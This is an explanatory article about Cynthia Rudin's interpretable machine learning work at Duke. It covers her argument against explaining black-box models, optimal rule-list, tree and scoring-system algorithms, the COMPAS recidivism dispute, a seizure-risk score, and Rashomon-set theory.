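# Cynthia Rudin's Interpretable Machine Learning Lab at Duke and the Case Against Black Boxes

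## The lab and its argument against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin is an American computer scientist who directs the Interpretable Machine Learning Lab at Duke University in North Carolina. She works on machine learning, in which a computer builds a predictive model from past cases, such as records of who repaid a loan, which patients had seizures, or which prisoners were rearrested within two years. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that nobody can follow how they get from the facts of a case to a prediction. A common remedy is to build the black box anyway and explain it afterwards. Rudin thinks this is a mistake wherever a prediction can lead to somebody losing their freedom, health or home. She argues that people should build models they can understand from the start, and that these will usually be as accurate or only slightly less so.

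Rudin received her doctorate from Princeton in 2004, according to her Duke University faculty page, *Cynthia D. Rudin*. She went on to Columbia and then MIT before coming to Duke in 2017, as Duke Magazine's *Beyond AI's Black Box* recounts. Her group was formerly called the Prediction Analysis Lab. In October 2021 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence named her winner of its Squirrel AI Award, for work that protects and improves human life, and she received it at the association's 2022 conference. She has also worked on the early theory of AdaBoost (an algorithm that combines many weak predictors into a strong one), the Series Finder program for spotting linked crimes, which she built with police in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and PaCMAP, a method for drawing data with many variables as a flat map.

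### Manholes in New York

Rudin traces her views to a job she began in 2007, while at Columbia, helping New York's power company, Con Edison, predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. About 1% of Manhattan's manholes did so each year, she told Quanta Magazine in *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*. The messy data included trouble tickets that dispatchers had typed in free text and accounting records for cables from as far back as the 1890s.

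Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that she expected sophisticated algorithms to help, but boosting and support vector machines, two of the most powerful methods of the day, gave no improvement over logistic regression, an old statistical method that adds up weighted variables and turns the total into a probability. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, puts the difference between algorithms on a fixed dataset at 1% or less. Showing the models to engineers did raise accuracy. One version relied on the number of neutral cables at a manhole. The engineers told her that neutral cables did not belong in the model, and the team found a flaw in the database. In a test on unseen data, inspecting the top 10% of the final ranking could have prevented up to 44% of the period's fires and explosions,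 according to AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022).

This is one project, described by someone with a thesis to defend, but the mechanism is plausible and easy to miss. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset can't measure the improvement that comes when someone reads the model, notices something absurd and fixes the data.

### What counts as a black box

*Stop Explaining*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, is the standard statement of the case. In it Rudin uses "black box" for two different things: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that its owner keeps secret. Outsiders checking a complicated public model can see which variables it takes in and try to analyse its parts, but they may be unable even to query a secret model, however simple it is. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, seems to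 be a black box only because it is secret.

Rudin declines to give an all-purpose definition of an interpretable model, because what people can follow depends on their field. She writes that the model's form usually obeys some constraint that makes it useful to someone or matches what experts know about the domain. For example, the constraint might be that predicted risk never falls as some variable rises. For tabular data, which has rows and columns of meaningful variables such as age or income, the usual constraint is sparsity, the use of few variables or rules, since people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Sparsity doesn't help with images, where a single pixel means nothing. Rudin describes a spectrum, from models in which a reader can see how all the variables act together to models with only a light restriction on their form. This breadth makes it easier for her to maintain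 that she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, and she says openly that her optimism depends on letting each field define interpretability for itself.

Rudin uses "post-hoc explanation" to mean a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of the behaviour of a finished black box. It describes how the black box works, which may differ from how the world works. One common kind comes from LIME, a widely used tool that fits a simple linear equation to the black box's outputs near one case. Another is the saliency map, a heat map laid over an image to mark the regions that most influenced the output.

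The paper covers only high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting. Interpretable models take more computation and more expert time to build, and Rudin told Quanta Magazine that the effort is hardly worth it for something like advertising. For a bail decision, she thinks the analyst's time matters much less than the harm a flawed model could do. Her 2022 survey with five co-authors, *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, set out a research agenda for the technical side of building such models.

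### Five objections

Rudin begins by calling it a myth that there is always a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, a belief that makes black boxes look necessary. She thinks the trade-off rarely exists for tabular data. Her example of the myth is a chart from a 2016 call for proposals by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as methods become easier to explain. The chart has no units on either axis and no data behind it. She asks whether anyone would think it fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep neural network and conclude that interpretable models are worse. If an equally accurate interpretable model is available, a defender of black boxes has few benefits to set against her other complaints.

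Her next objection is that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If it were completely faithful to what the model computes, she argues, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong on 10%, and a user who cannot tell which 10% has no good reason to trust it on any particular case.

A subtler problem, which she considers more important, is that two models can compute the same outputs in different ways. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history without ever seeing race. Both variables are correlated with race in American data, so a second model could imitate its predictions fairly well using only race. Presenting the second model as an explanation of the first would badly mislead a judge, because the first doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the journalists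 at ProPublica made this error when they fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She would rather people called such imitations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

Explanations also leave out too much. Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two saliency maps that look essentially the same, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label, so they show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. She also complains that papers often print only the map for the correct label, which makes the method look more informative than it is.

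Opaque scores are also hard to combine with information that isn't in the database. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and the judge is supposed to factor that in. If the score is opaque, the judge can't tell how much to adjust it and may not even know that an adjustment is needed. With an interpretable model, the judge can immediately see that the seriousness of the crime was left out.

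Finally, complicated procedures invite human error. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, which people type in. Rudin supposes that 1% of entries are wrong, and notes that over half of all forms would then contain at least one error. If errors are independent, the share is nearly three in four, because the chance of an error-free form is 0.99 to the power of 130, or about 27%. This is an argument against having so many inputs, and it applies equally to a fully published formula of that length. Opacity makes the problem worse because it hides the effect of an error, and a post-hoc explanation gives the troubleshooter a second model to debug.

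### Whether an imperfect explanation is useless

The faithfulness objection has drawn the most philosophical attention, and it depends on the inference that an imperfect explanation is untrustworthy. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, agrees with Rudin that explanation models compute a different function from the black box and sometimes disagree with it, but he denies that they therefore fail to give significant understanding. Scientists often use models that are deliberately false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they never interacted. They do interact, but a student who learns the law still understands something real about gases. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours using a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction.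 Fleisher thinks LIME can work this way too, as a deliberate simplification that picks out one pattern in a system too complex to understand as a whole.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that an explanation can succeed despite containing falsehoods, and asks which falsehoods are harmless. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model's makers assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only five kilometres while nitrogen from farms went much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption had to be dropped. On one influential philosophical account, a simplification is legitimate if it distorts only factors that make no difference to the outcome. The gas law meets this standard because the correction terms for interactions between molecules are almost zero at low pressure. Sullivan applied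 the same standard to counterfactual explanations and to the leading methods that rank a model's variables by importance, and found that they often failed it. She also cites tests in which the best variable-ranking method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and others in which researchers got LIME and a rival tool, SHAP, to hide the variable that mattered most.

Rudin's argument from falsity is therefore incomplete, but her practical worry still holds. Physicists know where the gas law breaks down, but a loan officer reading a LIME printout has no comparable way to tell when the explanation is wrong.

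Rudin herself gives an example of an explanation that is partial but perfectly faithful, which is a reason not to push the logical version of the argument too far. An appendix to *Stop Explaining* describes a lending model made of hundreds of conditions, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. The bank only has to show a rejected applicant the condition that applied, such as a recent delinquency together with a high share of delinquent accounts. That condition explains the decision exactly, though it is only a small part of the model. This works because the model consists of rules, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a neural network.

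### Secrecy, gaming and counterfactuals

Companies defend black boxes as intellectual property. Rudin does not dispute the commercial logic, and calls it the one major obstacle she can see no way around except through policy. She objects that other people bear the harm when a model fails. A firm that sells a risk score loses nothing when a typing error keeps a prisoner in jail. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality readings from a proprietary BreezoMeter model that rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders could not find out why. Secrecy also encourages complexity, since a rival could easily reconstruct a very simple secret model from its outputs. More recently, Rudin has treated readability and full disclosure as separable. Duke University lists a 2025 paper by Zhong, Chen and Rudin titled *Models That Are Interpretable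 But Not Transparent*.

A related defence of black boxes is that people will game a model once they can read it. Rudin answers that a score open to gaming was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness, she argues, applicants who raise their score will become more creditworthy, which benefits everyone. This argument is convincing when the variables cause the outcome, but weaker when they are only correlated with it, because people can then change the variables without changing their risk. Elsewhere in the same paper, she says that models of rearrest are predictive, not causal.

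A counterfactual explanation lets a lender keep its model secret while telling an applicant what change would have reversed the decision. Rudin objects that there are usually several such changes. One applicant might have qualified either by cutting debt by $5,000 and raising savings by half, or by finding a job that paid $500 more a week. The useful one to name is whichever is easier for that applicant, which the lender does not know. The applicant may not know either until they try to earn more and find it harder than they expected.

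### Whether tested accuracy is enough in medicine

Sullivan notes that some philosophers reject the demand for explanation altogether and would judge models by their reliability instead. Their best examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer's return, until trials refuted it. On this view, preferring a readable model to a more accurate one leads to avoidable deaths.

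Rudin told Quanta Magazine that people used to come up after her talks and yell that they tested their models carefully and needed nothing more. In the same interview, she answered that a doctor has to know whether the model even applies to the patient at hand. *Stop Explaining* gives the example of a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on the image by a type of machine and is not direct evidence about the patient's lungs. Such a network can score well in testing and fail when the hospital buys new equipment. The comparison with drugs is also inexact, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients, while a test on stored images measures only agreement with past labels. A trial of the model in use would remove much of that difference. The two sides conflict only where the readable model is less accurate, and Rudin says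 she has not found such a case.

Rudin's remark that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem in the X-ray case concedes that post-hoc explanations can be useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) build on that kind of usefulness in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They point out that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that patients rely on them anyway. Their best evidence is a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system's output came with a saliency map than without one. With the map, the radiologists followed the system more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong.

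That is a real gain from the tool Rudin mocks with her husky and flute. But the comparison was between a black box with a map and the same black box without one, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with an interpretable model. Hatherley and colleagues also report worse results, including one study in which explanations made people defer more to the machine and another in which they lowered the joint performance of human and machine.

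### Whether people catch more errors

Rudin's case relies on the assumption that people do better with a model they can read. Two sets of experiments tested this assumption, and neither produced the results one would expect from her argument.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues ran two online studies with 168 participants each for their 2022 paper *It's Just Not That Simple*. Participants who worked in education saw models that predicted which Portuguese students would fail, and those who worked in real estate saw models that predicted which houses near Seattle would sell for $645,000 or more. Every participant used one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box (a random forest, which pools the votes of many trees), with or without a SHAP chart of how much each variable had contributed. They had to predict the model's output for a new case and name its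 most important variable. The researchers found no significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models on either task, and participants rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. Many participants who saw a decision tree named the variable at the top as the most important.

Several limitations weaken the result somewhat. All participants, including those with a bare black box, received a list of the variables that mattered most overall, so nobody faced a completely unexplained model. Bell and colleagues concede that the wording of the second task misled some people. Each survey took around ten minutes, which is a poor substitute for a professional's daily use of the same score. The result still casts doubt on the assumption that people can understand a decision tree without further explanation.

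The more troubling evidence is about mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people over four experiments and asked them to price New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear regression with either two or eight variables. Half of the people who had a model saw its coefficients, and the other half saw only its inputs and prediction. The predictions were identical across conditions for all the apartments used in the comparison, so any difference in behaviour came from the display.

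People who saw the two-variable model with its coefficients were the best at guessing what it would predict. They followed its advice no more closely than people with the eight-variable black box, although following it would have made them more accurate. The researchers had also deliberately included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected that price less than people who could not. This effect appeared again in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, but not in a third, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In a fourth, it appeared only among people who were not warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients overloaded people with information, so they paid less attention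 to the apartment itself.

Since the hidden model was the same simple regression, the experiments compare two ways of presenting a model and provide little evidence about neural networks. The participants were laypeople, whereas Rudin has in mind judges, doctors and engineers. *Stop Explaining* ties interpretability to the field and the people in it, so she could fairly reply that a model that overwhelms its users is not yet interpretable for them. But she would then have to measure interpretability in users rather than judge it from the form of the model.

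One detail of the design still supports Rudin's argument. The researchers knew how to build the trap because they had read the model and seen that it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Like Con Edison's engineers with the neutral cables, they had time to think as they inspected the model itself, while their participants were pricing one apartment after another.

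## Finding small models for courts and hospitals

Rudin's advice to use small, readable models is only practical if somebody can find good ones, and that is a hard computing problem. Her lab has written a series of algorithms for it, most of which look for the model with the lowest value of the same quantity:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

Size means the number of rules in a list, or the number of leaves in a decision tree (the end points where the tree gives its prediction). The number λ is the penalty for each rule or leaf. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is justified only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. A tree with 5 leaves and 30% error scores 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, which beats a tree with 8 leaves and 28% error, at 0.28 + 0.08 = 0.36. If λ were 0.005, the larger tree would win. The data don't determine λ, so the analyst has to decide how much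 accuracy to give up for a smaller model.

### Why the search is hard

Suppose a dataset has 20 yes-or-no variables and a decision tree can test at most four of them in a row. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of possible trees at about 8.4 × 10^18. The count is easy to reproduce from the bottom up. At the last level, the tree can stop or test one of the 17 remaining variables, which makes 18 options. One level higher, it can stop, or test one of 18 variables and have any of those 18 options on each side, which makes 1 + 18 × 18² = 5,833 possibilities. Two more steps give about 646 million and then 8.4 × 10^18. A computer that checked a million trees a second would need more than 260,000 years to check them all.

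CART, the standard tree algorithm since 1984, avoids the problem by being greedy. It picks the question that best separates the cases at that point, repeats this within each branch, and never revisits a choice. This can produce a bad tree. For example, a machine might fail when exactly one of two switches is on, with each switch on half the time. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict failure, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for picking either switch, although a tree with four leaves that used both would never be wrong.

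Greedy trees usually come closer to optimal on real data. Earlier comparisons cited in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) found an average gap of 1 to 2 percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, though it reached 10 on some datasets. The greedy trees that CART builds are often optimal or close to it, but an analyst who has only the greedy tree can't tell whether it is far from optimal.

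### Rule lists with a proof attached

An early alternative was Bayesian rule lists, which Rudin developed with Benjamin Letham, Tyler McCormick and David Madigan to predict strokes. The method collects conditions that are common in the data and assigns every possible list a probability, which is higher for lists that are short and fit the data well. It then searches by making random changes to a list, such as adding or moving a rule. This tries many more lists than a greedy search, but when it stops, nobody knows how far the result is from the best list.

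*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) solved this with an algorithm called CORELS, which builds lists from the top down and keeps track of the best score so far. Suppose that score is 0.35, λ is 0.01, and CORELS has reached a partial list of three rules that misclassifies 33% of all the training cases. Later rules apply only to cases the first three did not cover, so they can't correct those mistakes, and each one adds another 0.01. Every list that starts this way must score at least 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36, so CORELS can discard them all without examining them. With 100 candidate rules, this eliminates 9,409 lists with one or two further rules, plus all the longer ones.

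Other bounds cut the search further. No optimal list can have more than 35 rules in this example, because the penalty for 36 rules would by itself exceed 0.35. A rule that catches fewer than 1% of the cases can't belong to an optimal list, since deleting it would reduce the penalty by more than it could increase the error. When several orderings of the same rules catch the same cases, CORELS keeps only the most accurate. Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of reasonable size without this last step.

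Once CORELS has examined or excluded every list, the best one it has found is provably optimal. On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, it generally found the best list within seconds and proved it optimal within about 10 minutes.

The proof covers only lists made from the candidate rules, on the training data, at the chosen λ. It doesn't show how well the winning list predicts new cases, but when Angelino and colleagues tested that, CORELS did as well as CART or better. Rudin points out that when a greedy algorithm produces a poor model, an analyst can't tell whether the search failed or the type of model was too restrictive. The proof of optimality rules out a failed search.

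### Optimal trees, and nearly optimal ones in a second

Trees are harder to optimize than lists because a tree can grow at any of its leaves. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019) adapted the bounds from CORELS to produce OSDT, which it describes as the first practical algorithm for optimal trees on yes-or-no variables. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced GOSDT, which was faster by several orders of magnitude. Much of the speedup came from solving each subproblem only once. Different series of questions can lead to the same group of people, and the best way to divide that group further doesn't depend on which questions led to it, so GOSDT identifies each subproblem by the people in it. If the user stops it early, GOSDT reports how far from optimal the current tree could be.

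Rudin's survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* stated that the best methods of 2021 could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no variables in about 10 minutes. Rudin and her coauthors hoped for algorithms as fast as CART.

LicketySPLIT, which Babbar and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes close to that. They noticed that the questions near the leaves of good trees tend to be ones a greedy algorithm would choose, so careful searching matters mostly near the top. For each possible first question, LicketySPLIT completes the tree greedily and scores the result. It keeps the question whose tree scores best, then repeats the process in each branch. On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Washington, with trees up to five questions deep, GOSDT took around 1,000 seconds and LicketySPLIT about one. A related algorithm, SPLIT, which searches the top levels fully, took about 10. The loss in accuracy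 was negligible, but LicketySPLIT doesn't provide the proof of optimality that was CORELS's main selling point.

Hospitals often need a model that identifies the patients in most danger first. The lab's falling rule lists do this by making the predicted risk drop from each rule to the next. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to trees that branch only where branching improves the fit enough.

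### Scoring systems

Doctors and parole boards have used point scores for much longer than computers have existed. A scoring system adds up a few whole numbers, and a table turns the total into a risk. SLIM, which Berk Ustun and Rudin published in 2015, chose the points by minimising misclassified cases plus a penalty for each variable used. That gives a yes-or-no prediction. Their later algorithm RiskSLIM produces probabilities, by minimising

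average of log(1 + exp(−y × total)) + λ × number of variables used

Here y is +1 for people who had the outcome and −1 for people who did not, and each variable's points must be a whole number from −10 to 10. The first term is the logistic loss, which logistic regression also minimises. It is much larger for confident mistakes. For example, a total of 3 gives a loss of 0.05 for somebody who went on to have a seizure and 3.05 for somebody who did not.

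With 20 variables there are about 3 × 10^26 ways to assign the points. RiskSLIM searches them with cutting planes. The logistic loss is shaped like a bowl, and a flat sheet that touches the bowl at one spot lies below it everywhere else. Several sheets together form a rough floor under the bowl. The algorithm looks for the whole-number assignment of points where the floor plus the penalty is lowest, computes the true loss there, and adds a new sheet that touches the bowl there. The floor rises toward the best solution found, and when the gap closes, that solution is provably optimal. Each new sheet needs only one pass through the data, so the algorithm can handle very large numbers of patients, but large numbers of variables are an obstacle. Rudin puts the running time at a few minutes for a moderate number of variables.

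Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression would be much easier, but it treats each coefficient separately. Suppose three symptoms have coefficients of 0.4 and a fourth has 1.6. Rounding turns these into 0, 0, 0 and 2, so a patient with the three milder symptoms gets a total of 0 instead of 1.2. An algorithm that chooses all the points together can compensate, for example by giving one of the three a full point. Doctors who build scores by hand face the same problem. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables before RiskSLIM helped him finish a screening scale for adult ADHD.

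FasterRisk, which Jiachang Liu, Chudi Zhong and colleagues published in 2022, returns to rounding but does it more carefully. It first finds many good sparse models with fractional coefficients. It then tries multiplying each model by different constants and rounds the coefficients one at a time, each time choosing the direction that adds least to a bound on the loss. In the example above, multiplying by 2.5 gives 1, 1, 1 and 4, with no rounding error. The user gets a collection of scores to choose from, but without RiskSLIM's proof of optimality.

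A single number of points can't describe the effect of some variables, such as age when both the very young and the very old are at high risk. A generalized additive model gives each variable its own curve. The same group's fast method for sparse additive models, also from 2022, builds each curve from steps at chosen thresholds and penalises the number of steps. As a result, most variables drop out and the remaining curves are simple enough to draw. The method can handle thousands of variables in minutes.

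### Three rules against COMPAS

The best-known CORELS model predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
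4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, these rules make about as many errors of each kind on the Broward data as COMPAS does, but they use two or three inputs while COMPAS uses more than 130.

Simple models can match COMPAS, but neither is very accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS was correct about 65% of the time in Broward County, and Hu and colleagues' optimal tree was correct on 66.9% of the data it was fitted to. The comparison is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but a model that is wrong about one defendant in three is a weak basis for jailing anyone. The rules also may not work as well in other places. Rudin's group compared models from Florida and Kentucky in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) and concluded that each place needs its own.

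The number of inputs is also disputed, which matters for Rudin's argument about typing errors. Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, rejected the count of 137 in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to Dressel and Farid. It said that most of the 137 items record a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score.

Rudin's own paper with Wang and Coker, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), supports the company on this point. It lists the questionnaire items behind each COMPAS score, and the general score uses 26, plus two ages. At her 1% error rate per input, about 25% of forms with 28 inputs would contain a mistake, compared with 73% of forms with 130. The CORELS model, with three inputs, would still do much better, at 3%.

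Some of these errors have harmed people. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but couldn't show that it had changed his score, because the formula was secret. Typing errors can affect simple scoring systems too. Rudin and colleagues also describe a California defendant who was released before trial and killed a bystander after someone mistyped his long record into a simple system.

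### The dispute over racial bias

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had labelled about 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. A regression also linked being black to higher scores after adjusting for age, criminal record and other factors.

Northpointe, as the company was then called, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose that police rearrest 60% of the people labelled high risk and 20% of those labelled low risk, whatever their race. In a group of 100 people with 75 labelled high risk, 50 are not rearrested, and 30 of those 50 (60%) had the high-risk label. In a group of 100 with 25 labelled high risk, 70 are not rearrested, and 10 of those 70 (14%) had the label.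 The label carries the same chance of rearrest in both groups, but false alarms are much more common in the first. Whenever the groups' rearrest rates differ, an imperfect score must fail one test or the other.

Rudin and colleagues challenged the regression. The COMPAS documentation describes a score that falls by a fixed amount with each year of age. If so, the people with the lowest score at each age, who mostly have no earlier record, should form a straight line on a graph. Instead, their scores fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 until 50, and by 0.021 after that. Black defendants in the Broward data tend to be younger, so a regression that handles age badly can make an effect of youth look like an effect of race. After subtracting their estimated age curve from the scores, the researchers found that adding race barely improved predictions of the remainder. In their best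 model, it reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

This weakens ProPublica's case but doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's published results compare age bands, such as defendants under 25 with middle-aged ones. Age bands are also crude, so a milder form of the objection still holds. More importantly, the researchers had no data for the 22 items on work, education and drug use. One COMPAS question asks how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage. If answers like that raise black defendants' scores, COMPAS could disadvantage them without using race as an input. The researchers acknowledge that COMPAS may rely on such questions, but only the company can check.

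Others have also criticised ProPublica's analysis. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had failed to show bias. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had mistakenly kept some rearrested people whom its two-year cutoff should have excluded, which raised the apparent rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%. This mistake is also a problem for Rudin, whose group used ProPublica's data for its own models. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns more generally that such datasets contain many measurement biases and errors. Arrest data, for example, reflect what the police do as well as what the people arrested did.

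Publishing the formula would have settled much of this argument, but a published formula can still be unjust. The CORELS model predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. A parole score from 1928 openly counted being a "recent immigrant" against a prisoner. In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green objects to all risk scores. He argues that they don't make decisions objective, because using them leaves much room for discretion, and that they are a poor tool for challenging prison's central place in American justice.

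Rudin and colleagues answer that people can argue about a model's fairness far more easily when they can read it, and that letting defendants check the calculation is itself a form of fairness. They also found that a model based on age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. A readable model lets a court see that it is punishing defendants for being young, but whether it should do so is a moral question that a search algorithm can't settle.

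### A seizure score for intensive care

The lab's clearest practical success is in hospitals. Critically ill patients can have seizures with no visible signs, and untreated seizures can damage the brain. Doctors detect these seizures with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Continuous monitoring takes equipment and expert time, so hospitals have to decide which patients need it and for how long.

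Aaron Struck, Berk Ustun and colleagues published the 2HELPS2B score in 2017. They built it with RiskSLIM from more than 5,000 EEG recordings. The name is a reminder of what to count:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than **2 H**z (two cycles a second) | 1 |
| Occasional **e**pileptic-type discharges | 1 |
| Repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or separately on both (**l**ateralised) | 1 |
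| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern (**p**lus features) | 1 |
| An earlier **s**eizure | 1 |
| **B**rief bursts of rhythmic discharges | **2** |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% or more |

The risks come from the logistic formula 1 / (1 + exp(3 − total)). Each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. A patient with an earlier seizure and brief rhythmic bursts has 3 points, which means a 50% chance of a seizure.

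Struck and colleagues tested the score in 2020 on the records of 2,111 other patients at six centres. The predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 4.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.7 in the original data. The researchers then worked out how long to monitor each patient before the remaining risk dropped below 5%. If the first hour of EEG shows no seizure, monitoring can stop for patients with 0 points. Patients with 1 point need 12 hours of monitoring, and those with 2 or more need at least 24.

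Rudin has put the resulting cut in monitoring time at about 64% per patient, enough for the same equipment to serve nearly three times as many people. A hospital can't easily get such a large gain from a score its doctors don't trust. But the figure measures only time saved. The 2020 study used existing records and did not compare the health of patients whose doctors used the score with that of patients whose doctors did not.

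In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a written statement to the US Senate, Rudin says 2HELPS2B is as accurate as any black box that anyone could build from the same patient data. Her claim is limited to that data, which consists mostly of patterns that neurologists have already picked out of the EEG. Finding those patterns is the difficult part, so a model that starts from them can be very small. A computer that had to find them in the raw recording would need something like a neural network.

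## Why simple models can match complex ones, and the rule proposed for regulators

Rudin claims that in lending, as with seizures, a small model can match any black box built from the same data. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and several universities. Entrants received people's credit histories and had to predict who would default on a loan. According to Rudin, the organisers did not think an accurate interpretable model was possible, so they told entrants to build a black box and explain it.

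In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin, Zhong and colleagues compared seven kinds of model on the 23 variables in FICO's data. A random forest classified 69.7% of the test cases correctly, an eight-layer neural network 72.2%, boosted trees 72.3% and logistic regression 73.1%. The best result, 73.8%, came from a readable model that scores groups of related variables and combines the group scores. Most of these gaps are smaller than the variation between test samples, about 2 percentage points. A decision tree with only seven leaves, which GOSDT found in 8.1 seconds, reached about 72%.

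The statistician Leo Breiman wrote about this pattern in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin thinks the effect explains why accurate models often don't have to be complex, though Breiman himself believed they usually did.

### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model in a class that satisfies

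error on the training data ≤ lowest error in the class + θ

where θ is a small tolerance, such as 0.01. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class that lies in the set. If 50 out of 10,000 possible models qualify, the ratio is 0.5%. The lab's tree algorithms apply the tolerance to error plus the size penalty, and usually state it as a percentage. If the five-leaf tree that scored 0.35 earlier is the best one, a 3% tolerance puts the cut-off at 0.3605, so the eight-leaf tree at 0.36 is in the set too.

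Linear models and scoring systems illustrate why a large set of models might contain a simple one. Here the complex class is all linear models, and the simple class is scoring systems with a few whole-number points. Two models are close if their outputs differ little across the data.

1. Inside the Rashomon set, mark out balls of models. Each ball contains everything within a distance δ of its centre, and the balls don't overlap.
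2. Assume that every good complex model has a simple model within δ of it. Then each ball contains at least one simple model.
3. Everything in the balls belongs to the Rashomon set, so these simple models are all nearly as accurate as the best complex one. If 40 balls fit, there are at least 40 of them.

The argument also assumes that the loss changes smoothly, so that models a distance δ apart differ in loss by at most K × δ for some fixed K. If K is 1 and δ is 0.01, moving to the simple neighbour raises the loss by at most 0.01.

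The argument depends mainly on the closeness assumption, which implies that the best complex model has a simple neighbour whose loss is at most K × δ higher. This holds however few other good models there are, and a larger set of good models only adds more simple ones. Rudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable and cite a proof that a single tree can reproduce any collection of boosted trees. But the single tree is deeper and could be far too big to read. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

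They also give a version in which the size of the set matters more. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, and the simple class is like a random sample of them, then a class of 526 simple models has at least a 99% chance of including a good one. They call this example artificial, and real ratios are much smaller. Heile and colleagues cite estimates that even a large Rashomon set is only about 10^-37 percent of all possible trees. At that ratio, a random sample would need more than 10^39 models.

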